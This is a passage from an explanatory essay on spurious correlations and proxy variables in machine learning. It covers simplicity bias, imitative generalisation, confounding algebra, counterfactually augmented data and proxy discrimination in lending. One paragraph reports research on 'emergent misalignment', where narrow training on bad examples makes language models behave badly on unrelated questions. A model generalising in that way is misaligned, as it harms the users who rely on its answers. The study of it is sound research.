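where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants. Complex functions are therefore rare among the possible settings of the parameters, and training is less likely to end up at one. In line with this, when Scimeca and colleagues took a network that went by shape, disturbed its parameters enough and trained it again, it came to rely on colour.

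The same team repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age always varied together. Networks tended to rely most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' perfect scores on photographs where they varied together, so the networks were probably also using something that nobody had labelled. They favoured ethnicity because it was easier to learn, which is unrelated to whether using it is morally acceptable, and it is often the cue people would least want a model to use.

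Researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists definitions based on the shape of the decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs and the length of the shortest program, among others, and expects them mostly to agree outside specially constructed cases. The strength of the bias toward simple features also depends on the type of network. Paren trained small transformers (the design behind most language models) and plain multilayer networks to report whether a hidden half of a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, which gets harder as the string gets longer. The transformers handled noisy labels better but had trouble learning long, highly predictive patterns even with a lot of data, while the plain networks kept improving as the data grew. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters at the same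 width setting, and different training settings, so the design may not explain all of these differences.

### Ties in large pretrained models

A large pretrained model has already learned a lot about dogs and snow before it is trained on labelled huskies, so it might choose between rules that predict equally well more like a person would.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which feature two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 would use when two features fitted the labels equally well. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples. For instance, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, and the model then had to label a positive restaurant review. Both versions usually relied on sentiment rather than topic, length or punctuation. On tasks that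 compare two pieces of text, the base version tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions relied on meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that the instruction training may have included similar tasks.

A strong bias was hard to override. When the researchers wanted the less obvious feature, the instruction-trained version followed it on 30.5% of the test cases. Telling the model which feature to use raised that figure by 24.2 percentage points. Adding examples that settled the ambiguity raised the original 30.5% by 21.1 points, so the model still followed the wrong feature about half the time.

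Those models are old, and newer evidence is mixed. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet are known to rely on texture where people rely on shape, so they may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance during training makes image models rely more on shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) argues that the usual test, which puts one object's texture on another object's shape, is unreliable for large models. That test finds no clear preference in OpenCLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions, but the paper's own benchmark consistently finds that they favour shape. If the new benchmark is right, these models are more like people in this respect than the older test suggested.

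*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best frequently relied on them. Extra training on synthetic examples helped with unseen patterns but lowered overall performance. Making models larger may not help. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), stronger spurious correlations in the training data made language models worse at recalling facts about people and less likely to respond that they had no information about someone. Models with 1 billion parameters were no more resistant than models with 100 million, though both are very small by current standards.

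Researchers can also easily mistake a model's choice for a bias. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, studied models that receive a picture and a text that contradict each other. The researchers could predict which one a model would follow from the strength of the evidence in each, the model's prior beliefs and its bias towards one medium. A model biased towards pictures may still follow the text if the text is stronger evidence.

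What a model learned earlier also affects how it generalises from narrow training. Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, a finding called "emergent misalignment". In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after such training from its internal activity on the same questions beforehand. In one case, they also varied the learning schedule to look for a version that fitted the training data as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

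A developer can try to make a model rely less on easy features. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) recommends identifying the training examples that a small model is slow to learn and repeating them more often. This wouldn't help with the huskies, because the white pixels give the right label for every photograph and there are no counterexamples to repeat. A weaker simplicity bias also isn't always better. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), whether a stronger bias went with better performance depended on the task.

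### Imitative generalisation

Another approach is to make the human prior part of the training objective. Alignment researchers proposed this in 2020 and 2021 under the names "learning the prior" and "imitative generalisation", but it is still more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

In the husky example, let D be the labelled photographs, in which every husky is on snow, and let D′ be a new set without labels in which some huskies are on grass. The people available to label D′ know what dogs are but can't tell all the breeds apart, and D is too large for them to study. The scheme looks for a text z, such as a guide to recognising each breed, that they could use instead:

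1. People judge how plausible various candidate guides are, and a model learns to predict these judgements. In practice people would compare two guides at a time, because putting a number on one is difficult.
2. People look at single photographs from D and judge how likely a given label is if the guide is correct. A model learns to predict these judgements too.
3. A search procedure uses the two models to find the guide z* with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum is over all the photographs x in D and their labels y. As the search reaches new kinds of guide, people judge some of those as well, so that the models remain accurate.
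4. People read z* and use it to label a random sample of photographs from D′.
5. A final model trains on these labels and then labels the rest of D′.

The formula in step 3 is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The probability of a guide given the data is proportional to P(z), its prior probability, multiplied by the probability that it gives to each label. (This treats the labels as independent once the guide and the photographs are fixed.)

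The procedure is designed so that people, rather than a network, extend the rule from snow to grass. Each network only has to predict human answers on the same kind of material it was trained on, which networks are good at. z* depends on the whole of D, but nobody has to look at more than one photograph at a time. The final model can still make mistakes too rare to show up in the random sample.

Training an ordinary classifier to explain its answers, and penalising explanations that sound wrong, would not tie the explanations to the way the classifier works. It could rely on the snow while its explanations described ears. In imitative generalisation, by contrast, a guide gets credit only for the predictions that people make when they use it.

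### Counting in bits

With logarithms to base 2, the formula measures everything in bits, and a rule loses one bit each time its prior probability halves. Suppose people consider the white-pixel rule a million times less plausible than the wolf-like-dog rule. Since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9, the white-pixel rule starts about 20 bits behind.

If the two rules give every label in D the same probability, the white-pixel rule stays 20 bits behind however many photographs D contains, and the prior decides. But suppose it predicts slightly better, gaining 0.01 bits per photograph on average. The number of photographs it needs to catch up is

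n = (prior gap) / (gain per example) = 20 / 0.01 = 2,000.

| Photographs in D | Lead of the white-pixel rule | Odds of white pixels against wolf-like dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −20 bits | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −10 bits | about 1 to 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 0 bits | about even |
| 10,000 | +80 bits | about 10²⁴ to 1 |

An average gain of 0.01 bits could come from a few unusual photographs. For example, a husky in a blizzard might be so blurred that the description of a wolf-like dog gives the label "husky" a probability of only 1%, while the white pixels give it 99%. That photograph favors the white-pixel rule by log₂(99) ≈ 6.6 bits. One like it in every 660 would produce the average gain of 0.01 bits, and three would almost cancel a prior of a million to one against that rule.

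The search could also consider a guide with a third rule, which is to go by the dog if it is visible and by the snow if it isn't. This rule predicts the blurred photographs just as well, and people would find it far more plausible than white pixels alone. It would also still work for a clearly visible husky on grass.

The prior can rank explanations of a pattern as well as patterns themselves. In the pneumonia records, "asthma protects the lungs" and "asthmatics die less often because doctors send them straight to intensive care" predict the same deaths. A doctor would find the second explanation much more plausible and, using it, would not predict a low risk for asthmatics at home. The prior can only favor that explanation if someone includes it among the candidates.

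### The same trade-off inside a network

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that ordinary networks already make a trade-off of this form, with simplicity in place of human plausibility. In their theory, a network trained on N examples behaves as if it were choosing the model p with the lowest total

L(p) + N × E[−log₂ p(y | x)],

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels with its help. A complicated rule has a high fixed cost, which it can recover only by saving bits on each example.

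In a test of the theory, networks had to report whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer, less accurately than its shape did but through a simpler rule. With few training examples, the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In another version, the images carried small watermarks that predicted the answer better than shape did but came in many different patterns, which a network had to memorise. The networks relied on shape at moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks as the data grew.

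Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. They estimated a feature's complexity from how quickly a network learns it, so the theory already included some information about the networks' learning, which makes the correlation somewhat less impressive. Real networks also switched gradually, and photographs rarely contain features as easy to separate as a colour and a watermark.

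The watermark result also matters for the human prior, because a rule that people find absurd will win in step 3 too if it keeps predicting slightly better and D is large enough. Under imitative generalisation, an odd rule therefore needs more evidence but isn't ruled out. Whether it keeps working on D′ still depends on whether D′ is similar to D in the relevant way.

### The training sum is not a held-out score

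The sum in step 3 runs over D, the same photographs that the search uses to choose z. A guide that lists the right answer for every photograph in D therefore gets a perfect sum. Such a lookup table would fail a held-out test, but in step 3 only the prior can keep the search from choosing it.

A sensible prior stops a rule that simply lists each photograph's label from scoring better than guessing. If there are 100 equally common breeds, then before seeing any labels, a particular list of labels for n photographs has a probability of 1 in 100ⁿ. Each entry lowers the rule's prior score by about 6.6 bits and improves its fit over guessing by the same amount.

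The prior also gives some protection against rules that fit by luck. If the plausible rule is true and gives the right probabilities, the chance that any particular rival predicts the data better by 20 bits is at most about one in a million. Someone could therefore search through a million false rules, each a million times less plausible than the true one, and expect no more than about one to make up that difference. But if people give odd rules too much prior probability, the search will find some that fit by accident, so it would be sensible to keep part of D out of the search and test z* on it.

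More data also affects the two kinds of score differently. A held-out score is an average, so more data makes it more precise but does not change what it estimates. The training sum grows with every example while the prior stays the same size, so the prior has less and less influence on the choice between rules unless their training sums tie.

Prequential coding, which Marty and colleagues used to score rules, combines features of both. A model predicts each label before training on it, and the method adds up the losses. Each example is new to the model when it makes its prediction, so memorising past labels doesn't help. A complicated rule usually takes longer to learn, and the extra losses act as a penalty for complexity. However, the method uses no human judgement of plausibility, and on D it would not favour the wolf-like dog over the snow.

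### Can people supply a good prior?

People are bad at assigning probabilities, even to fairly simple statements, and much of science consists of finding out that plausible ideas are wrong. Supporters of the scheme reply that AI systems could help people judge a rule, and that people could adopt the network's prior if they came to think it was better than their own. In theory, the scheme should therefore never do worse than ordinary training.

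This reply depends on people being able to tell when the network's prior is better. Data will correct some of their errors. If they rate a good rule as a thousand times less plausible than they should, the rule starts about 10 bits behind, but 1,000 examples will close that gap if the rule predicts each one 0.01 bits better than its rival. Data can't correct an error about two rules that predict equally well, and such ties are the main reason for using a human prior.

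Long guides are even harder to judge. If a guide makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If many of the claims repeat each other in different words, the chance is much higher. To estimate it, people need to know how the claims depend on one another, but nobody can keep thousands of claims in mind at once.

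Checking the claims a few at a time can miss a contradiction among them. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the claims are "the first coin is heads", "the second coin is heads" and "the coins match". Each claim has a probability of 1/2, any two are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true with probability 1/4. If the last claim is changed to "the coins differ", the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true together. A judge who looked only at pairs could not tell a reasonable guide from a contradictory one. The same can happen with larger groups of claims.

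### Can people read the rule?

People recognise many things that they can't describe. Showing someone a few huskies probably teaches them the breed better than a page of text. In an extreme case, a blind person labelling photographs from written instructions would need a guide to going through the pixels one at a time, finding edges, and building up from there to ears and tails. That guide would be too long to use.

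Pictures and diagrams would help, and so might an AI system that finds the relevant passages in an enormous guide. But to compete with ordinary training, a guide has to contain roughly everything the network would have learned from D, so it may need to be about as large as the network. Finding such a guide could also be much harder than training the network. The most predictive model of the world may not even use concepts that people have. For example, the invisible patterns in the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues predict the labels of ordinary photographs, but nobody knows how to put them in a breed guide. Limiting the search to readable rules would lose that accuracy.

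One proposed compromise is to let z be a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears" or "the final neuron detects huskies". The search would adjust the network and the notes together. People could then run the network to label a photograph without following every calculation, and the blind labeller could rely on a part marked "floppy ears".

However, the notes may be wrong. If a snow detector in the network has the note "husky detector", the predicted labels on D will be just as accurate. As a safeguard, people are meant to judge the plausibility of the network and its notes together. If they can see that a high value in the snow detector is enough to activate the husky detector, without any input from ears, tail or fur, they can reject the combination as implausible.

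But this relies on someone identifying the snow detector correctly. Looking at the photographs in D that activate the neuron most strongly wouldn't be enough, because they would all show huskies on snow, and the neuron could be detecting either one. To tell which, a person would have to trace how the network computes the neuron's value, or test it on a picture of snow without a dog or of a husky on grass.

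## How a missing attribute turns another variable into a proxy

In the husky photographs the dog was always visible, so the network could have used it instead of the snow. But in many datasets, the variable that matters is missing from the inputs or measured badly. A model trained on such data gives weight to other variables that carry information about the missing one, using them as proxies. This happens even with unlimited data and a model that has no bias toward easy features.

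### Two variables with a common cause

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, derive the effect in a small linear model. To give their variables names, suppose that a shop wants to predict its daily sales of cold drinks, y. Sunshine, z, makes the day hotter and also makes people buy sunglasses. Only the temperature, x₁, affects how many cold drinks people buy. Sunglasses sales, x₂, have no effect on y, and nobody records the sunshine. If every quantity is a difference from its average, then

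x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u₃,

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are independent random noise.

The model predicts y as β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and training picks the two weights that make the average squared error smallest. Let V₁ and V₂ be the variances of x₁ and x₂, C₁₂ their covariance with each other, and C₁ and C₂ their covariances with y. With plenty of data, the weights are

β₁ = (V₂C₁ − C₁₂C₂) / (V₁V₂ − C₁₂²)

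β₂ = (V₁C₂ − C₁₂C₁) / (V₁V₂ − C₁₂²).

If a, b, c, the variance of z and all the noise variances are 1, then V₁ = V₂ = 2, C₁₂ = 1, C₁ = 2 and C₂ = 1. The weight on temperature is (4 − 1)/3 = 1 and the weight on sunglasses is (2 − 2)/3 = 0. Sunglasses sales correlate with drinks sales, but they don't improve the prediction once the model has the exact temperature.

Suppose instead that the shop has a cheap thermometer, which adds a random error with variance s to each reading. The error is unrelated to everything else, so the covariances stay the same and only V₁ changes, from 2 to 2 + s. The weights become

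β₁ = 3/(3 + 2s) and β₂ = s/(3 + 2s).

A high reading could now mean a hot day or a thermometer error. High sunglasses sales make a hot day more likely, so the model uses both the reading and the sales. As s grows, the weight on the reading approaches 0 and the weight on sunglasses sales approaches 0.5, the same weights as for a shop with no thermometer.

The weight on sunglasses is justified as long as the weather keeps affecting sunglasses sales in the same way. But suppose the shop starts discounting sunglasses on dull days. A moderate discount could cancel the effect of the sun, so sunglasses sales no longer depend on z. A bigger discount could reverse the effect, so sales rise on dull days as much as they used to rise on sunny ones. The table gives the average squared error in each case for a model trained before the discount, assuming the variance of sunglasses sales doesn't change.

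| Temperature data | Weights (β₁, β₂) | Error before the discount | Error if the link to sunshine vanishes | Error if it reverses | Error of a model without sunglasses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact (s = 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy (s = 1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.6 | 1.76 | 1.92 | 1.67 |
| None | (0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Without a thermometer, using the proxy reduces the error from 3 to 2.5, and a held-out test from before the discount would correctly show this improvement. After the discount, the same model does worse than one that predicts average sales every day. If the link keeps a fraction t of its old strength, the error is 3.5 − t, so the proxy helps whenever t is above 1/2. This is the same threshold as in the simulation by Machlanski and colleagues.

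With the noisy thermometer, the proxy helps little before the discount and does little harm after it. Measuring the right variable better, even imperfectly, therefore removes much of the danger. The algebra doesn't depend on why x₁ is missing, so it also applies when a developer removes an attribute on purpose.

The asthma rule arose similarly. The model's inputs left out intensive care, so asthma became a proxy for it. In this case, however, asthma directly influenced the missing variable rather than sharing a cause with it.

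Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited number of examples represents the meanings of words imperfectly, and that this acts like measurement noise on x₁, even though the network receives every word exactly. They present this as an analogy, not a result.

### More data doesn't help

Scientists often try to rule out a common cause by "controlling for" it, which means including it in the regression. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how this fails when the measurement is poor. The paper simulates 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling for people's seven-point ratings of how hot the day felt reduced it only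 to 0.33.

The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variance came from the actual temperature. Westfall and Yarkoni consider this fairly typical of a single question in psychology. In the shop example, a reliability of 0.4 corresponds to s = 3, which would give the thermometer and sunglasses a weight of 1/3 each, even though sunglasses have no effect on drinks sales.

In 10,000 runs of Westfall and Yarkoni's simulation, a standard significance test found a link between ice cream and deaths 92% of the time, instead of the 5% expected when there is no link. Larger samples make such false findings more common because the extra data gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

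They also found that false findings were most common when reliability was moderate. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this pattern to the assumption that both predictors are equally unreliable. If only the common cause is noisy, measuring it less reliably always strengthens the false link.

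The shop example behaves the same way. With noise only on temperature, the weight on sunglasses, s/(3 + 2s), always rises with s. If the record of sunglasses sales has the same amount of noise, the weight becomes s/((s + 1)(s + 3)). This weight peaks at about 0.13 when s is about 1.7 and then falls, because a very noisy sales record isn't a useful proxy either.

A scientist would be wrong to conclude from any of these weights that ice cream causes drownings. But ice cream sales are useful to someone who has only the heat ratings and wants to forecast deaths under the same conditions.

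### When the label causes the features

The derivation assumed that x₁ causes y. This fits a paid worker who reads a film review and labels it positive or negative, because the text determines the label. But if the label is the reviewer's own rating, it is more likely that the reviewer's opinion caused the words. Kaushik and colleagues also analyse this case, in which exact measurement is not enough to remove the proxy.

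Let y be the reviewer's opinion, which influences the use of words like "excellent" (x₁). Let q be the film's genre, which influences the use of words like "horror" (x₂). Opinion and genre are correlated through a hidden common cause z. For instance, low budgets might make films both worse and more likely to be horror films. If every coefficient and noise variance is 1, then V₁ = V₂ = 3, C₁₂ = 1, C₁ = 2 and C₂ = 1. The same formula gives

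β₁ = (6 − 1)/8 = 5/8 and β₂ = (3 − 2)/8 = 1/8.

The model gives the genre words some weight even though it has every word of the review. Reviewers with the same opinion can write quite different things, so the wording is an imperfect sign of the opinion, and the genre adds a little information. Measurement error on x₁ makes this worse. With an error variance of 1, the weights are 5/11 and 2/11.

### Correct predictions from the wrong tastes

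A forecaster may not care why sunglasses predict drinks sales. The reason matters more if the aim is to learn about a latent variable, which is something nobody observes, such as what customers like. Steinhardt (2018) argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a model can predict the observed data well and still be wrong about its latent variables.

In the post's main example, a model infers from the drinks people buy how much they value each one. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. Steinhardt lists three possible results and expects some mixture of all three in practice. If another variable correlates with temperature, the model may treat it as a sign that someone likes cold drinks. The model may also become less certain about everyone's tastes, or it may infer that people value the drinks more equally than they do, so that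 random influences can explain their changing choices.

Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose half of all purchases happen on hot days, and everyone has the same tastes: 80% choose a cold drink on a hot day and 20% on a cool day. Half the customers wear sunglasses, and they make 90% of their purchases on hot days, while the others make only 10% of theirs on hot days. The share of sunglasses-wearers who choose a cold drink is then

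0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

and for the others it is 0.26. A model with no temperature data can't do better than to predict these two figures. But anyone who reads them as tastes will conclude that sunglasses-wearers love cold drinks. On a cool day the model will still predict that 74% of them choose one, when only 20% do. If the data don't include sunglasses either, the model will predict 50% for everyone, as if customers hardly cared, although they have a clear preference on any given day.

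Steinhardt's general argument starts from the distinction between well-specified and mis-specified models. A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data, and mis-specified otherwise. If the model is well-specified, choosing the parameters that predict best also recovers the true ones, given enough data and some technical conditions. If it is mis-specified, there may be no true parameters to recover. For example, when a straight line is fitted to y = x², the best slope is 1 if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 5 if x is spread evenly between 2 and 3. More data from either range won't show which slope is right.

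A customer's tastes have a true value even if the model is wrong about them. But training only rewards the model for predicting purchases, so an internal variable labeled "taste" doesn't necessarily match what the customer wants.

In a follow-up, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans apply this to programs that infer people's goals from their actions. Someone might do a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that infers they enjoy boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model with the right goal could get 100%, but small errors in how it represents the plan could push it below 99%, and the model with the wrong goal would then score higher.

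A model can also get a person's preferences wrong when it lacks information about that person. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed people act rationally, apart from random noise, was very confident that she didn't care about the task. A model that allowed for procrastination never became confident of this.

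They consider the objection that more detailed predictions would expose the wrong goal, since people who study for an exam don't behave quite like people who study for fun. They find this reasonable but not reassuring, because a similar expectation about language models proved wrong. Linguists had expected models built on the tree structure of grammar to beat ones that used only the sequence of words, but the simpler models predicted text better.

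### Objections to Steinhardt's argument

The correlation between sunglasses and hot days in the drinks example is real, and more data would confirm it. Steinhardt's post also uses the correlation between margarine consumption and the divorce rate as an example. In one of several objections in the comments, Rafael Harth argued that this correlation is probably a coincidence, so a model that uses it is overfitting. He is right about margarine, but his objection doesn't apply to the drinks example.

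Adhyyan Narang argued that the problem is the data, not the model. There may be too little data, which can cause trouble even for a well-specified model, or there may be plenty that isn't rich enough to identify the latent variable. The second description fits the drinks example better than "mis-specified" does, because the figures of 74% and 26% are exactly right for the recorded variables and the only error is reading them as tastes.

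Roger Dearnaley objects that a capable AI system wouldn't be stuck with one model. If the data followed a curve, it would stop fitting straight lines and try a parabola. Trying new models works in that case because the data contain the curvature, but it can't recover temperature from records of drinks and sunglasses alone. A system that acted like a researcher could look up the weather or run an experiment. That would probably solve the problem, but by collecting the missing attribute rather than by fitting the old data better.

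Another commenter, Chantiel, doubted that anyone could build a well-specified model of a person, and suggested calling the best-performing parameters "true". Newtonian physics is also wrong, but we can still meaningfully say that gravity at the Earth's surface is 9.8 metres per second squared. The comparison is good, but that figure works for many kinds of falling objects, while the supposed taste of sunglasses-wearers gives wrong predictions on cool days.

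Steinhardt's proposal uses this difference by counting a latent value as good if it leads to good predictions in a wide variety of situations, including ones that could have happened but didn't. Ilya Shpitser, another commenter, did not see how counterfactuals get around mis-specification. They do at least give a stricter test, but Steinhardt admits it is less clear how to train a model to pass it, because we usually don't observe what would have happened.

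### Writing the counterfactuals by hand

For text, people can write some of the missing cases. Kaushik and two colleagues had earlier given paid workers labeled film reviews and asked them to edit each review so that the opposite label fit, changing only what was necessary. The original and edited reviews together are called counterfactually augmented data. A simple classifier trained on the original reviews had learned "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive. A worker who makes a review of a horror film positive changes words like "awful" but leaves "horror" in place.

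Suppose that 70 out of 100 horror reviews are negative. Editing all of them adds 70 positive and 30 negative horror reviews, which makes 100 of each. The word "horror" then carries no information about the label.

The linear model shows why this works even with measurement error. In the ideal case, each review with values (x₁, x₂, y) gets a partner with values (−x₁, x₂, −y). Across each pair, the products x₂y and x₁x₂ cancel, so C₂ and C₁₂ are both zero. The numerator of β₂, V₁C₂ − C₁₂C₁, is then zero however much noise there is in V₁. This holds whether the words cause the label or the label causes the words.

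Kaushik and colleagues tested whether the edited words correspond to x₁. If they do, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a model rely more on proxies and reduce its accuracy most on text from other sources. Replacing all the other words should reduce accuracy there less, or even improve it. They tried this on 1,700 film reviews with a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that here works from word counts, and with BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. They also tested BERT on an inference task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. For that task, they replaced words that people had marked as relevant. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the tests from other sources.

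| Model and task | Words replaced in training | Accuracy on test from the same source | Accuracy on test from another source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVM, film reviews | Edited words | 87.8% → 76.7% | 79.9% → 51.5% (Yelp) |
| SVM, film reviews | All other words | 87.8% → 78.0% | 79.9% → 81.4% (Yelp) |
| BERT, film reviews | Edited words | 87.4% → 69.0% | 83.7% → 52.3% (Yelp) |
| BERT, film reviews | All other words | 87.4% → 71.3% | 83.7% → 70.1% (Yelp) |
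| BERT, inference | Marked words | 91.6% → 71.9% | 75.6% → 53.3% (MNLI) |
| BERT, inference | All other words | 91.6% → 85.4% | 75.6% → 70.8% (MNLI) |

The SVM behaved as predicted. Without the edited words, it still classified film reviews fairly well but was close to guessing on Yelp business reviews. On the edited film reviews it scored 17.1%, much worse than guessing, because the words it now relied on all pointed to the original label.

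The BERT results support the theory less clearly. Replacing 10–30% of the other words raised BERT's accuracy on Yelp to about 85%, but replacing all of them lowered it to 70.1%. The inference task only included sentence pairs with at least ten marked words, so many pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones. Replacing all the marked words therefore often destroyed more of the text than replacing all the unmarked ones, which may explain part of the difference.

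Training on the edited reviews also improved results on text from other sources. With 3,400 training reviews in each case, BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews when half of the training reviews were edited and 80.0% when all were originals. On Twitter posts, the scores were 82.8% and 72.6%. On the original held-out film reviews, however, BERT scored 88.5% with the edited reviews and 90.2% without them.

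Kaushik and colleagues add that proxies don't always fail on new sources. A link between genre and opinion in book reviews might also hold for audiobooks, though not for kitchen appliances.

### What the edits leave out

An edit removes the link between the label and everything the worker didn't change, including things that matter. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a picture caption about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. A worker turns the true statement "the two children are eating" into a false one by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, like "horror" in the film reviews, so a model may learn to ignore it. The model could then fail to label "the three children are eating" as false.

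A proof for a linear model shows that training on edits that change only some of the genuine features can be worse than training on no edits. Under simplifying assumptions, this happens when the edited features account for less than about 77% of the total strength of the genuine ones. In experiments with 1,400 natural language inference examples per training set, a model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new examples of that kind. It scored 55.0% on examples where the edit changed a negation, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on ordinary examples. Using more kinds of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on text from another source.

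Edits can also create new proxies. If workers often make a statement false by inserting "not", then "not" becomes a better predictor of the label. Joshi and He found that human edits to inference examples made this bias worse. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, gives a similar warning about programs that swap keywords from an incomplete list.

Language models can now write the edits much more cheaply. The four earlier rewriting programs that Kaushik and colleagues tried all gave less accurate classifiers than human edits did. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used GPT-5 mini to edit the first sentence of each inference pair and left the second unchanged. A phrase in the second sentence such as "nobody is", which had always appeared with the label "contradiction",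 then appeared equally often with another label. After training on a mixture of edited and ordinary pairs, a small model got both versions of an example right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary held-out examples fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the same procedure produced the edited test examples, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of edits.

A language model asked to change one quality of a text may also change others. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this problem in reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score another model's answers. If answers rewritten to be better also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to favor length. The paper proposes adding pairs in which neither answer addresses the question and labeling each pair a tie, so that the reward model learns to disregard the remaining differences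 between the answers.

All these methods require someone to know what the label would be in the edited case. A worker can tell that a rewritten film review is now positive. A doctor could just as easily write a record of an asthmatic with pneumonia whom the hospital sent home, but would not know whether the patient would have died.

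## Attributes withheld on purpose and how to test for proxy use

A variable can also be missing because someone left it out on purpose. Many laws forbid lenders, employers and insurers to base decisions on race, sex and other "protected attributes", and the simplest way to comply is to exclude these attributes from the model's inputs. Researchers call this "blindness" or "fairness through unawareness", and few of them think it is enough.

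If race helps to predict the label, a model trained without it can use other data that correlates with race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans, with no data on skin colour. The system uses postcodes to predict who will default, and where people of different races live in different places, a postcode is a strong clue to race. Computer scientists call this a "redundant encoding". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists names on CVs and browsing histories as other examples. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, adds the high school a loan applicant went to and the paternity leave an employee took.

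Deleting the proxies as well can leave a model with almost nothing to predict with. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, examined the algorithms that help American courts decide whom to detain before trial and concluded that nearly all the inputs correlate with race. Many of those inputs are also relevant to the decision for reasons unrelated to race.

### When is an input a proxy?

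Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates a variable's capacity, meaning how accurately someone could infer the protected attribute from it, from its use, meaning whether it affects the model's output. A variable that has both may still not be a proxy. The result of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race in a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia. In a loan model, the same result would look very suspicious.

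An input's capacity to act as a proxy also depends on the population and on the other inputs. The language people speak at home is a much better sign that they are immigrants if the model is also given their country of residence.

The US Federal Reserve counts a variable as a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its association with a protected group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that this makes the answer depend on what the model is predicting. The genetic test suggests that it should. Still, a lender with many variables to check may want a screen that doesn't depend on the task, and Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes one. It flags a variable if, for any of its values or ranges, the share of people who belong to the group is at least

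T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is how many times higher the odds of membership must be than in the population as a whole. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the applicants, but 37% for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require odds about 614 times higher for the smaller group, so proxies for small minorities would rarely be caught.

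### Three definitions and one postcode

Under the omitted-variable account, a variable is a proxy for a protected attribute to the extent that a model trained with the attribute relies on the variable less than a model trained without it. Tschantz traces this account back to at least a report by the US Federal Trade Commission.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxy discrimination by what happens when someone changes the proxy. A score R is free of it, for a proxy P, if

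Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p, as if applicants had moved to postcode p, and letting everything that depends on the proxy adjust. Looking at people who already live there would not be the same, because they may differ in other ways. Changing a postcode is also much easier to imagine than changing someone's race.

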